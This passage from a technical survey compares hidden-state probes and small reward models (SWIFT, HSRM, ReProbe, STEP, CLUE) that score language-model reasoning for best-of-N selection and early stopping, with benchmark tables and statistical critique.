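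This is of doubtful practical use with closed models. Guo and colleagues name GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as models whose logits users can obtain, but they tested open models with the full set of logits. Commercial interfaces that report probabilities usually give them for only the few most likely tokens. The companies that run these models have full access, so they could use either version.

### Combining SWIFT with a reward model

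A scorer that reads hidden states and one that reads text may make different mistakes, so Guo and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. The first rescales each scorer's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the N solutions, then averages the two scores for each solution. The second ranks the solutions by each score and gives every solution the worse of its two ranks. A solution that SWIFT ranks first and the reward model ranks ninth gets a 9, so it loses to a solution with ranks 3 and 2, which gets a 3.

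Combining SWIFT's scores with a reward model's often improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, but not noticeably on MATH, where the reward models were much weaker than SWIFT. A developer who already runs a reward model can add SWIFT with almost no extra compute, but one who uses SWIFT alone would lose its compute savings by adding a reward model.

### A new scorer for each generator

Each generator needs its own SWIFT scorer, because the weights apply to particular positions in that generator's hidden states. Guo and colleagues call the overhead negligible compared with training the generator. This is true of fitting the weights, but producing the training data takes more work. Generating the 48,000 solutions for one dataset takes as much computation as answering 3,000 questions with best-of-16 selection, and each solution must be checked against a reference answer. Accuracy was also still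 rising at 6,000 training questions, so the best results might need more data.

The main experiments also used a new scorer for each dataset. A single scorer for several tasks would spread the training effort over more questions. aster2024 has released one for MATH, GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, trained on 10,000 problems from another mathematics collection, DeepScaleR. It is intended only for solutions generated by Ministral-8B.

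## HSRM and ReProbe: scoring a solution by its reasoning steps

Two methods from 2026 use the steps of a worked solution to score it. HSRM (Hidden-State Reward Model) reads one hidden state at the end of each step and gives the finished solution a single score. ReProbe scores each step separately, so a program can also drop an unpromising solution before the generator finishes it. Both compete with process reward models hundreds or thousands of times larger. HSRM does worse than the best of these on hard problems, while ReProbe roughly matches them.

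### From step endings to one score

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) splits each solution at blank lines and at line breaks that follow a full stop. It takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token before each break and at the end of the solution, which gives at most 100 vectors per solution. At two bytes per number, 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers take up 0.8 MB, while all the states that SWIFT reads in a 500-token solution take up 135 MB.

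A linear map first shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. A two-layer Transformer encoder then updates each step's vector with information from the other steps. HSRM averages the updated vectors over all steps, and a final linear map turns the average into the score. The network has 2.1 million parameters for the smallest generator and about 3.4 million for the largest.

### Ranking solutions to the same problem

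Gekhman and colleagues kept question difficulty out of their probe by training it on one correct and one wrong answer to each question. Li and Zhu build the same comparison into the loss. Let P be the set of correct solutions to a problem, N the set of incorrect ones, and s_i the score of solution i. The loss for that problem is

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) / (|P| × |N|)

where the sum runs over every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j. Each term equals −log σ(s_i − s_j), which is the DPO loss that Guo and colleagues tried for SWIFT.

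Suppose two correct solutions score 2.0 and 0.5, and an incorrect one scores 1.0. The correctly ordered pair (2.0 and 1.0) has a loss of 0.31, and the wrongly ordered pair (0.5 and 1.0) has a loss of 0.97, so the average loss is 0.64. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the loss unchanged. A scorer that only recognizes easy problems raises all the scores for a problem together, which doesn't reduce this loss but would reduce cross-entropy a lot.

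If the samples for a problem are all correct or all wrong, there are no pairs, and the formula would divide by zero. Li and Zhu leave such problems out of training because the samples offer no contrast between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. This excludes mostly very easy and very hard problems, but drawing many samples keeps some of them. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability of getting at least one correct solution is 34% with eight samples and 96% with the 64 that Li and Zhu drew.

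HSRM's loss does not tie the scores for one problem to the scores for another, so HSRM is probably a poor guide to which problems need more samples. LiLaVe's scores can help identify those problems.

Li and Zhu compared three losses on solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, HSRM selected a correct solution 85.9% of the time with the pairwise loss and 83.9% with cross-entropy, with within-question AUROCs of 0.718 and 0.687 respectively. On MATH-500, the pairwise loss also gave a higher AUROC than cross-entropy (0.620 versus 0.587), but the accuracies of 66.9% and 66.6% differed by less than the variation between training runs. The third loss, ListMLE, requires a complete ranking of the solutions, including an order among the correct ones that the labels don't provide. Its results fell between the other two. For SWIFT, training on pairs made no difference to accuracy, so the benefit of pairwise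 training for selection seems small and unreliable.

### Best-of-8 selection with HSRM

Li and Zhu generated solutions with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with thinking mode switched off. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. They trained on 500 problems from GSM8K, 150 each from MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and 20 from AIME, and tested on the remaining problems with eight samples each. To label the solutions, they used a matching program and then had a language model check the answers that the program had rejected. The check found 7,650 correct solutions among them, 3% of the total. Labeling these as wrong would have trained HSRM to penalize unusual formatting.

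The main baseline was EORM, a verifier with 55 million parameters that reads the solution as text. HSRM was at least as accurate as EORM in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. It also beat EORM by 3 to 8 percentage points in all six combinations of three Llama models with GSM8K and MATH-500. But with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, HSRM picked a correct solution for only 56.8% of the problems, even though the eight samples included one for 87.1%.

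The stronger competitor was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model introduced in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). It has about 3,500 times as many parameters as HSRM, and Li and Zhu used it without further training. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K but trailed it on the three harder benchmarks, by the most on AIME. Li and Zhu did not test the 72-billion-parameter version.

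On AIME, HSRM's accuracy ranged from 9.1% with the smallest generator to 21.7% with the largest. For three of the four generators, it did no better than whichever of several simple scores, such as log-probability or length, turned out best. Li and Zhu attribute the reward model's lead to its size and specialized training. HSRM's small training set may matter as much, since it had only 20 AIME problems, minus any that the generator never solved. The test set had only 70 problems, so each problem is worth 1.4 percentage points.

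Like the paper on SWIFT, the one on HSRM doesn't include majority voting.

### How much the steps add

Li and Zhu also varied what the scorer reads, using Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K.

| Input | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 82.23 | 0.519 |
| Last hidden state | 86.11 | 0.691 |
| Hidden states at all step endings | 86.32 | 0.714 |
| The same, from the last four layers | 86.86 | 0.724 |
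| Text and hidden states (last four layers) | 86.23 | 0.707 |

An AUROC of 0.519 is barely better than chance, so the text-only accuracy of 82.23% is probably close to what picking solutions at random would give. Li and Zhu conclude that HSRM's advantage comes from the hidden states. However, the text-only scorer was a network of 2.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on solutions to at most 500 problems. The result shows that such a small scorer needs the processing that the generator has already done. It doesn't show that the text lacks the information needed to score a solution, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores solutions from text alone.

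Reading the hidden states at the end of every step, instead of only the last hidden state, raises accuracy by just 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between five training runs of the same scorer. Accuracy also hardly changed when Li and Zhu replaced the Transformer encoder with a simpler network that processes each step separately and averages the results. As with LiLaVe and SWIFT, much of the signal seems to be in the last tokens.

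The choice of hidden states matters more when the model reasons at length. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models write a long train of thought, often with false starts, before the solution. On MATH-500, Li and Zhu compared reading the states at the end of every step in the whole text with reading only those in the solution.

| Generator | Thinking | States read | Accuracy (%) | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
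| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | Solution | 67.14 | 0.631 |
| | On | Whole text | 82.00 | 0.669 |
| | On | Solution | 83.67 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | Solution | 77.62 | 0.657 |
| | On | Whole text | 86.33 | 0.672 |
| | On | Solution | 87.00 | 0.884 |

Most of the rise in accuracy comes from thinking mode itself, which produces more correct solutions to choose from. Leaving out the deliberation improves the ranking, especially for the 4-billion-parameter model. Li and Zhu suggest that a hidden state in the middle of the deliberation may reflect a wrong idea that the generator later corrects. Xi and colleagues also chose a token that comes after the reasoning.

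The increase in AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884 raised accuracy by only 0.67 points. The AUROC covers only problems with both correct and wrong solutions, and there are probably few of those because the generator is so accurate. The accuracies and their standard deviations are consistent with three training runs tested on 100 problems each. If so, the gain is two more correct answers out of 300.

### ReProbe: a score for every step

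*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) scores each step separately, using a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters. One version of the probe reads the hidden states of all layers at every token of a step. The other reads the logits of the most likely next tokens and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the five tokens before it. In both versions, a linear map and one Transformer layer process the tokens, and a small network turns the averaged output into the probability that the step is correct.

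Ni and colleagues identify the steps by asking the generator to write each one on a separate line. In thinking mode, where they can't control the format, they treat every sentence as a step.

Training requires a label for each step, and the correctness of the final answer doesn't provide one, because a solution can have three good steps before going wrong at the fourth. Process reward models have often relied on human labels, or on running the generator many times from each step to measure how often it reaches the right answer. Ni and colleagues instead used a language model as a judge. They had the generator write three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. The judge received the problem, the reference answer and the steps, and wrote an assessment of the solution. A second prompt turned the assessment into a list of ones and zeros.

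The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, in one setting and the generator itself in the other. Ni and colleagues call the second setting self-supervised, but the generator is still given the reference answer, so the method still uses outside labels. DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels on 95% of 17,067 steps from an existing dataset and 87% of steps in university-level proofs.

DeepSeek-R1 also produced the labels for the main test of how well probes find wrong steps, which could favour a probe trained on its judgments. Any such advantage must be small, because probes trained on the generator's own judgments did slightly better on average.

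The test used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly the share of wrong steps for random scores. On three sets of mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, random scores averaged 0.13, the best version of ReProbe averaged 0.50, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 0.51. ReProbe had a clear lead on planning tasks and general questions, although it was trained only on mathematics. As with pooled AUROC, however, a probe can raise its score by recognizing hard questions.

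Artem Shelmanov, one of the researchers, attributes ReProbe's good results outside mathematics to its reading a signal of confidence, which he calls "more or less universal across domains" in MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026). The experiments don't test this explanation. Nine confidence measures that need no training, including P(True), did only slightly better than random scores at finding wrong steps.

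### Choosing among ten solutions

For best-of-N selection, Ni and colleagues rank each solution by its lowest step score. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.95, and another has 0.70 at all four steps. The first has the higher average (0.79), but the second is chosen because its lowest score is higher. This rule makes sense when a single mistake makes the answer wrong. But it puts long solutions at a disadvantage, because each extra step is another chance for a correct step to get a low score.

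The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B with ten samples. ProofNet contains university-level proofs, StrategyQA general questions, and ScienceQA science questions.

| Selection rule | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | StrategyQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 92.4 | 95.6 | 74.1 | 86.8 | 92.7 |
| Majority voting | – | 97.6 | – | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Universal-PRM (7B) | 95.7 | 97.5 | 76.0 | 87.8 | 97.1 |
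| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 93.7 | 97.8 | 76.0 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, own labels | 94.4 | 96.1 | 78.5 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, R1 labels | 92.7 | 96.1 | 74.1 | 88.6 | 96.9 |
| ReProbe, attention, own labels | 94.4 | 97.5 | 73.6 | 88.6 | 97.1 |
| ReProbe, attention, R1 labels | 92.7 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 96.9 |
| Oracle | 99.3 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

Ni and colleagues report that ReProbe does best on every dataset except MATH. This is true if we count ties and use the best of its four versions for each dataset, but no single version leads on all of those datasets. Overall, ReProbe and the two reward models seem to perform about equally well, which is notable because ReProbe is some 750 times smaller.

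On GSM8K, both hidden-state versions score 1.5 points below majority voting. On ScienceQA, all four versions score 3 to 5 points above it, though majority voting does no better there than a single sample.

ReProbe also did less well in thinking mode. With Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy over five datasets averaged 60.6%, the same as choosing the solution with the highest probability. Universal-PRM reached 63.0%, and an older reward model, Math-Shepherd, 62.0%. In this setting, Ni and colleagues had trained the probe on a third as many solutions and cut them off at 1,024 tokens, so the training data left out the ends of longer solutions.

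### Steering the search

A probe that scores single steps can be used before a solution is complete. Ni and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. The generator writes five possible next steps for each of five partial solutions. ReProbe scores the 25 candidates, the program keeps the five with the highest scores, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.

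In the divisor problem, all five partial solutions might begin with the correct factorization of 360. Some of the next steps add one to each exponent before multiplying, and others do not. The search continues only from correct steps if ReProbe scores them higher, but if it scores the incorrect ones higher, the search may discard every correct partial solution and cannot recover them later. Best-of-N selection chooses once, at the end, when the hidden states contain more information. Beam search also takes more compute here, since generating 25 candidates per step produces about as much text as 25 full solutions.

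On GSM8K, beam search with the best version of ReProbe reached 98.8%, compared with 95.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Over seven datasets, the four versions of ReProbe averaged between 70.0% and 76.6%, while two reward models averaged 70.7% and 71.6%. Three of the four versions beat both reward models, but the gap between the best and worst versions (6.6 points) is larger than the best version's lead over the stronger reward model (5.0 points).

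On MATH, beam search reached at most 90.3% accuracy with any scorer, below the 92.4% reported for a single sample. If both results used the same test problems, beam search lowered accuracy, possibly because the five surviving solutions often share their early steps, including any mistakes in them.

HSRM could not do this job as it stands, because Li and Zhu trained it only on finished solutions. But training it requires only final-answer labels, while training ReProbe requires a judgment on every step. Ni and colleagues give the cost of these judgments as about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another.

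### Speed, and combining a probe with a reward model

ReProbe is faster than the reward models, but by less than its small size suggests. It took 13 to 14 seconds on 500 MATH solutions, compared with 34 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Some other reward models took over five minutes, but Ni and colleagues attribute such differences between reward models to how well the software was written.

A developer can also combine ReProbe with a reward model. Ni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the two scores, and it found wrong steps better than either score alone. With a reward model trained on human step labels, the area under the precision-recall curve on MATH rose from 0.586 to 0.613. They also tested calling the reward model only when ReProbe's estimate that a step was wrong exceeded a threshold. On MATH, this matched the reward model's result while skipping 56% of its work.

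### Dropping weak solutions during generation

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP, a method that uses step scores to save time with reasoning models. STEP starts 64 solutions in parallel. A two-layer network scores each step from the final layer's hidden state at the end of that step, and a solution's score is the average over its steps so far. When the GPU runs out of memory for the unfinished solutions, STEP drops the one with the lowest score. A weighted vote among the remaining solutions then decides the answer. STEP took 45% to 70% less time on average than a majority vote over all 64 solutions and was slightly more accurate.

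STEP's training labels are simpler than ReProbe's. Every step in a solution with a wrong final answer is labeled wrong, even if the step itself is correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this is inaccurate, but the scores still work well. In a separate test that dropped no solutions, they compared a plain vote over the same 64 solutions with votes weighted by the reward model's scores and by STEP's. The table gives accuracy in percent. HMMT is another hard high-school competition.

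| Generator | Vote | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Plain | 86.7 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| | Weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| | Weighted by STEP | 90.0 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Plain | 83.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| | Weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 83.3 | 71.7 | 66.4 |
| | Weighted by STEP | 85.0 | 75.8 | 68.5 |

STEP leads in all six comparisons, but its AIME gains are small. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it beats the plain vote by 3.3 points, which is four more correct answers out of 120 (30 problems over four runs).

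HSRM lost to the same reward model on AIME, and training data may explain much of the difference. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 of the generator's own long solutions to HMMT problems from 2012 to 2023, while HSRM was trained on 20 AIME problems. The reward model, which was not trained on either generator's solutions, may also have scored such long reasoning poorly.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B dates from January 2025, and researchers have since built process reward models on newer language models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains them on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and uses them to guide beam search. The papers on HSRM, ReProbe and STEP include none of these newer reward models.

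## CLUE: comparing a solution with past successes and failures

LiLaVe, SWIFT, HSRM and ReProbe all learn their parameters by minimizing a loss. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two averages, one of the hidden-state changes in past correct solutions and one of those in past incorrect solutions. The method, Clustering and Experience-based Verification, prefers new solutions that resemble the correct ones. In nine tests with 64 samples per question, a vote among the 16 best-ranked solutions was always at least as accurate as a vote among all 64. Returning only the best-ranked solution was less accurate than voting almost as often as it was more accurate.

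### Two averages and a distance

CLUE works with reasoning models, which write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they give an answer. It takes the hidden states of all layers at both markers and subtracts one from the other:

Δ = h_end − h_start

With L layers of D numbers each, Δ is a table of L × D numbers. Averaging these tables over past correct solutions gives the success centroid, V_s, and averaging them over past incorrect solutions gives the failure centroid, V_f. The distance from a new solution to a centroid V is

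d(Δ, V) = (‖Δ_1 − V_1‖ + … + ‖Δ_L − V_L‖) / L

where Δ_l and V_l are the rows for layer l and ‖·‖ is ordinary (Euclidean) length. CLUE labels a solution correct if it is closer to V_s than to V_f. To rank solutions, it uses only the distance to V_s.

Suppose the model has one layer, and its hidden state is two numbers. In two past successes, the hidden state changed by (4, 3) and (6, 5), so the average change is V_s = (5, 4). In two past failures, it changed by (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the average is V_f = (1, 1). Three new solutions to the same problem all start at (1, 2), because the hidden state at the opening marker depends only on the question.

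| Solution | State at the end | Change Δ | Distance to V_s | Distance to V_f | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 3) | (5, 1) | 3 | 4 | correct |
| B | (2, 6) | (1, 4) | 4 | 3 | incorrect |
| C | (10, 9) | (9, 7) | 5 | 10 | correct |

CLUE returns A. It ranks C last, below a solution that it labels incorrect, although C is much further from the failures than from the successes. Ranking by distance to V_s penalizes any unusual solution, even one that is further from the failures than a typical success is. Ranking by the difference between the two distances would put C first.

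The labelling rule is closely related to a linear probe. With one layer, a solution is closer to V_s exactly when

(V_s − V_f)·Δ > (‖V_s‖² − ‖V_f‖²) / 2

In the example, V_s − V_f is (4, 3) and the right-hand side is 19.5. The left-hand side is 23 for A, 16 for B and 57 for C. CLUE takes its weights directly from the two averages, whereas training a probe involves searching for the weights with the lowest loss. With several layers, the rule is no longer exactly linear.

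CLUE requires correctness labels to sort the past solutions, but it involves no optimization. For a generator with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the two centroids contain 262,144 numbers, almost as many as SWIFT has parameters. But computing them takes one pass through the data, and CLUE uses only two tokens per solution.

### Reranking 64 solutions

Liang and colleagues tested three reasoning models: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, Polaris-4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They sampled 32 solutions from each model for every problem in a set drawn from AIME competitions up to 2023 and the harder levels of MATH. They checked the answers with a program and computed the centroids from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions chosen at random.

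The table gives accuracy in percent with 64 new samples per question. DeepConf is a method that reranks solutions by the generator's token confidence.

| Generator | Test | Single sample | Majority voting | DeepConf | CLUE, best-ranked | CLUE, vote of top 16 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
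| | GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| | GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| | GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

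The vote among the top 16 beats majority voting in seven rows and ties in two. It beats DeepConf in six and ties in three. The largest gain over majority voting, 13.3 points for Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, is four problems out of 30. If only those four problems changed, and each change was as likely to hurt as to help, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. The other gains on AIME are one or two problems each. Still, voting among the top 16 or the top eight never did worse than majority voting, though voting among the top four did worse twice.

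The best-ranked solution alone beats majority voting in four rows, ties in two and loses in three. Comparing it with a single random sample shows how well the distance ranks solutions to the same question. CLUE gains 21.7 points over a random sample on AIME 2024 with Nemotron-1.5B, but the difference is between −2.7 and 7.5 points in the other eight rows, so most of these tests give only weak evidence of a useful ranking. As with LiLaVe, voting helps because one badly scored solution can't decide the result alone.

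### Comparison with GPT-4o as a judge

Liang and colleagues also had CLUE label individual solutions as correct or incorrect, and compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. On Nemotron-1.5B's AIME 2024 solutions, CLUE was right 80.9% of the time. GPT-4o was right 58.6% of the time when given only the text after the reasoning, and 47.5% when given the reasoning too.

On Polaris-4B's solutions to the same problems, CLUE was 81.1% accurate and GPT-4o was 80.1% accurate. But 79.2% of those solutions were correct, so calling every solution correct would have been nearly as accurate. GPT-4o also caught more of the incorrect solutions, 63.1% compared with CLUE's 51.3%.

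CLUE's advantage over GPT-4o was modest outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-verified, a set of questions from fields such as physics, law and finance, CLUE labelled 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's solutions correctly, using centroids computed from other WebInstruct questions, while GPT-4o labelled 54.0% correctly. Always choosing the larger of the two classes, which contained 2,737 of the 4,000 solutions, would have been correct 68% of the time.

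### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

The separation between successes and failures seemed to depend on how the model had learned to reason. Liang and colleagues compared Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, which learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, to DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B, which learned mainly by imitating worked solutions. When CLUE ranked the solutions from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-4B using each model's own hidden states, a vote among the top 16 at best roughly matched a vote among all of them.

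The researchers then ran each model's solutions through a second model and used the second model's hidden states to rank them. Accuracy on DeepSeek-7B's solutions rose from a baseline of 76.7% to 80.0% with hidden states from Nemotron-1.5B. Accuracy on Qwen3-4B's solutions was 83.3% with hidden states from Polaris-4B, compared with 80.0% with Qwen3-4B's own. These results suggest that the useful signal need not come from the model that wrote the solution.

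Liang and colleagues' explanation is that imitation trains a model only on correct reasoning, while reinforcement learning also penalizes mistakes and so teaches the model to represent the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning. However, each of these gains amounts to only one AIME problem. The DeepSeek-8B model in the main table also learned to reason by imitation, and the vote among the top 16 improved its accuracy on all three tests.

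### Judging intermediate answers in one chain of thought

An earlier study had found clear signals of correctness in models trained by imitation. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct, using five models trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement learning.

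Zhang and colleagues split the reasoning at paragraphs containing a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". A separate language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the reference answer. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. They tried linear probes and small networks with 16 or 32 hidden units. They chose a linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, though their selection rule favoured small probes among the ten most accurate.

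The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Dataset | Correct answers in training data | Probe accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 77% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| MATH | 77% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 35% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 44% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The accuracy figures look better than they are because the classes are unbalanced. On AIME, the reported precision of 0.37 and recall of 0.38 imply that about 12% of the test answers were correct, so a probe that rejected every answer would have been about 88% accurate. Class imbalance doesn't inflate the AUROCs, but they are pooled across questions. The probes were mostly well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14 over the 24 combinations.

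A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal, whereas Liang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning. Neither comparison isolates the cause. The probe for the instruct model was trained on at most 1,000 answers, one per problem, while the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on 6,259.

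Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the reasoning early. The program accepts the first intermediate answer whose score exceeds a threshold and discards the rest of the chain. On MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a threshold of 0.9 reduced the number of generated tokens by 19% and left accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 reduced it by 24%, and accuracy was 88.2%. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers and using a similar number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not test stopping when the same answer appears twice, which would require no probe.

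The probe did poorly in a broader test. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, trained it on ten datasets and tested it on six others, including medical, legal and financial questions. Across six reasoning models, its AUROC for the whole solution averaged 0.598 and its ECE averaged 0.197. A language model given only the text of the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.672. The best method that used hidden states reached 0.659, so better ways of combining the hidden states closed much of the gap.

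### Stopping one chain and choosing among several

A probe that only recognizes easy questions is useless for choosing among samples, but it can be good for deciding when to stop a chain. With a threshold of 0.85, the program might stop at the first answer to an easy question, scored at 0.95, and let the model finish reasoning on a hard one, scored at 0.40. If first answers to easy questions are usually right, this saves many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

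Calibration also matters for stopping because the program compares each score with a fixed threshold. Adding 0.2 to all the scores for one question could end its chain too soon, though it wouldn't change the choice among samples.

The answers in one chain also depend on each other. A later answer may repeat or correct an earlier one, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Continuing a chain helps only if the model can still recover, while a new sample starts afresh. Subhnil and colleagues looked at incorrect chains in which one step had made recovery almost impossible, all from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At the end of 81% of these chains, their probe still estimated the chance of a correct answer at 50% or more.

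Liang, Huang and colleagues used STEP to compare partial solutions to the same question, scoring the early parts of 256 solutions per competition problem. Given a correct and an incorrect solution, STEP ranked the correct one higher more often than token confidence did, and its ranking improved as more steps became available.

The first few tokens of a solution, however, may carry no signal about whether it is correct. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed an earlier probe that reads these tokens. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-question AUROC was 0.496, about chance. Bulut leaves open whether the same is true at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues apply their probe.

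### How simply is correctness encoded?

Comparing a solution with two averages can improve a vote, which suggests that part of the signal is simple. The average change in hidden states differs between successes and failures, and a simple function can detect the difference. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes also suggest this. But the successes and failures also come from different mixtures of questions, which alone can make the two averages differ.

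Take an easy question that the generator gets right 90% of the time and a hard one that it gets right 10% of the time, with equally many samples of each. Suppose the average change is m_E for the easy question and m_H for the hard one, whether or not the solution is correct. Then

V_s = 0.9 m_E + 0.1 m_H

V_f = 0.1 m_E + 0.9 m_H

V_s − V_f = 0.8 (m_E − m_H)

The centroids differ even though correct and incorrect solutions to the same question look alike. If the solutions to each question stayed close to their average, CLUE's labels would be right 90% of the time, but its ranking would be useless.

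Subtracting h_start doesn't prevent this, because it removes only what the hidden states contained before the reasoning began, and the question also shapes the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that differences between problems account for about 80% of the variation in directness, a measure of hidden-state movement. Subtracting each question's average change before computing the centroids would remove the effect, and in the example it would make the centroids identical, but Liang and colleagues did not do this.

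The CLUE paper also reports that the distance between the success and failure centroids grows from layer to layer and usually peaks near the top. It cites this as evidence that later layers separate successes from failures better. Two-dimensional plots of the solutions support this, but the distance alone doesn't, because hidden states usually get larger in later layers. Two groups can move further apart and still overlap just as much if their spread grows too. Since CLUE averages raw distances, layers with larger hidden states also count for more in its ranking.

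The gains over a random sample show that CLUE's distance sometimes reflects a difference between solutions to the same question, but they don't show what that difference is. It could be length, or how much the hidden states move. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the hidden states move from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change each token's vector most. In reasoning models, this score, which uses no labels, was generally higher for correct solutions, especially in mathematics and science, and less so in fields such as history and law. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, it still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length. CLUE's distance depends on both the size and direction of the change in hidden states, so some of its success may come from size alone.

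The 2026 conference version of the CLUE paper, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is more cautious than the first version, which called correctness a "geometrically separable signature". Its abstract describes "measurable geometric differences" and limits the method to tasks where a program or reference answer can determine correctness. Even a clear separation might reflect features visible in the text. Subhnil and colleagues' probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.81 on two Qwen3 models, but a classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

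## A well-calibrated probe that selects no better than majority voting

CLUE's two averages differ partly because correct and incorrect solutions come from different mixtures of questions, and a trained probe can exploit the same difference. Xi and colleagues measured how much of their own probe's success this explains. Its scores were 5 to 38 times better calibrated than the generator's verbalized confidence, and its pooled AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948. But choosing the highest-scoring of 32 samples was about as accurate as majority voting, because the probe was much weaker at ranking answers to the same question.

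### Calibration compared with verbalized confidence

Two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks, with ten samples per question at temperature 0.6. The benchmarks were TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open (questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA-Verified, which is much harder. Xi and colleagues prompted the models to think about how confident they were, then give an answer and a score from 1 to 100. The probe, which they trained only on TriviaQA, reads the last token before that answer.

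The table shows the calibration error for Qwen3-14B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE, verbalized confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Almost all of the error in verbalized confidence was overconfidence. When Xi and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into ten groups by verbalized confidence, the lowest group averaged 67.5%, but only 14.1% of its answers were correct. The probe's average score for that group was 19.1%.

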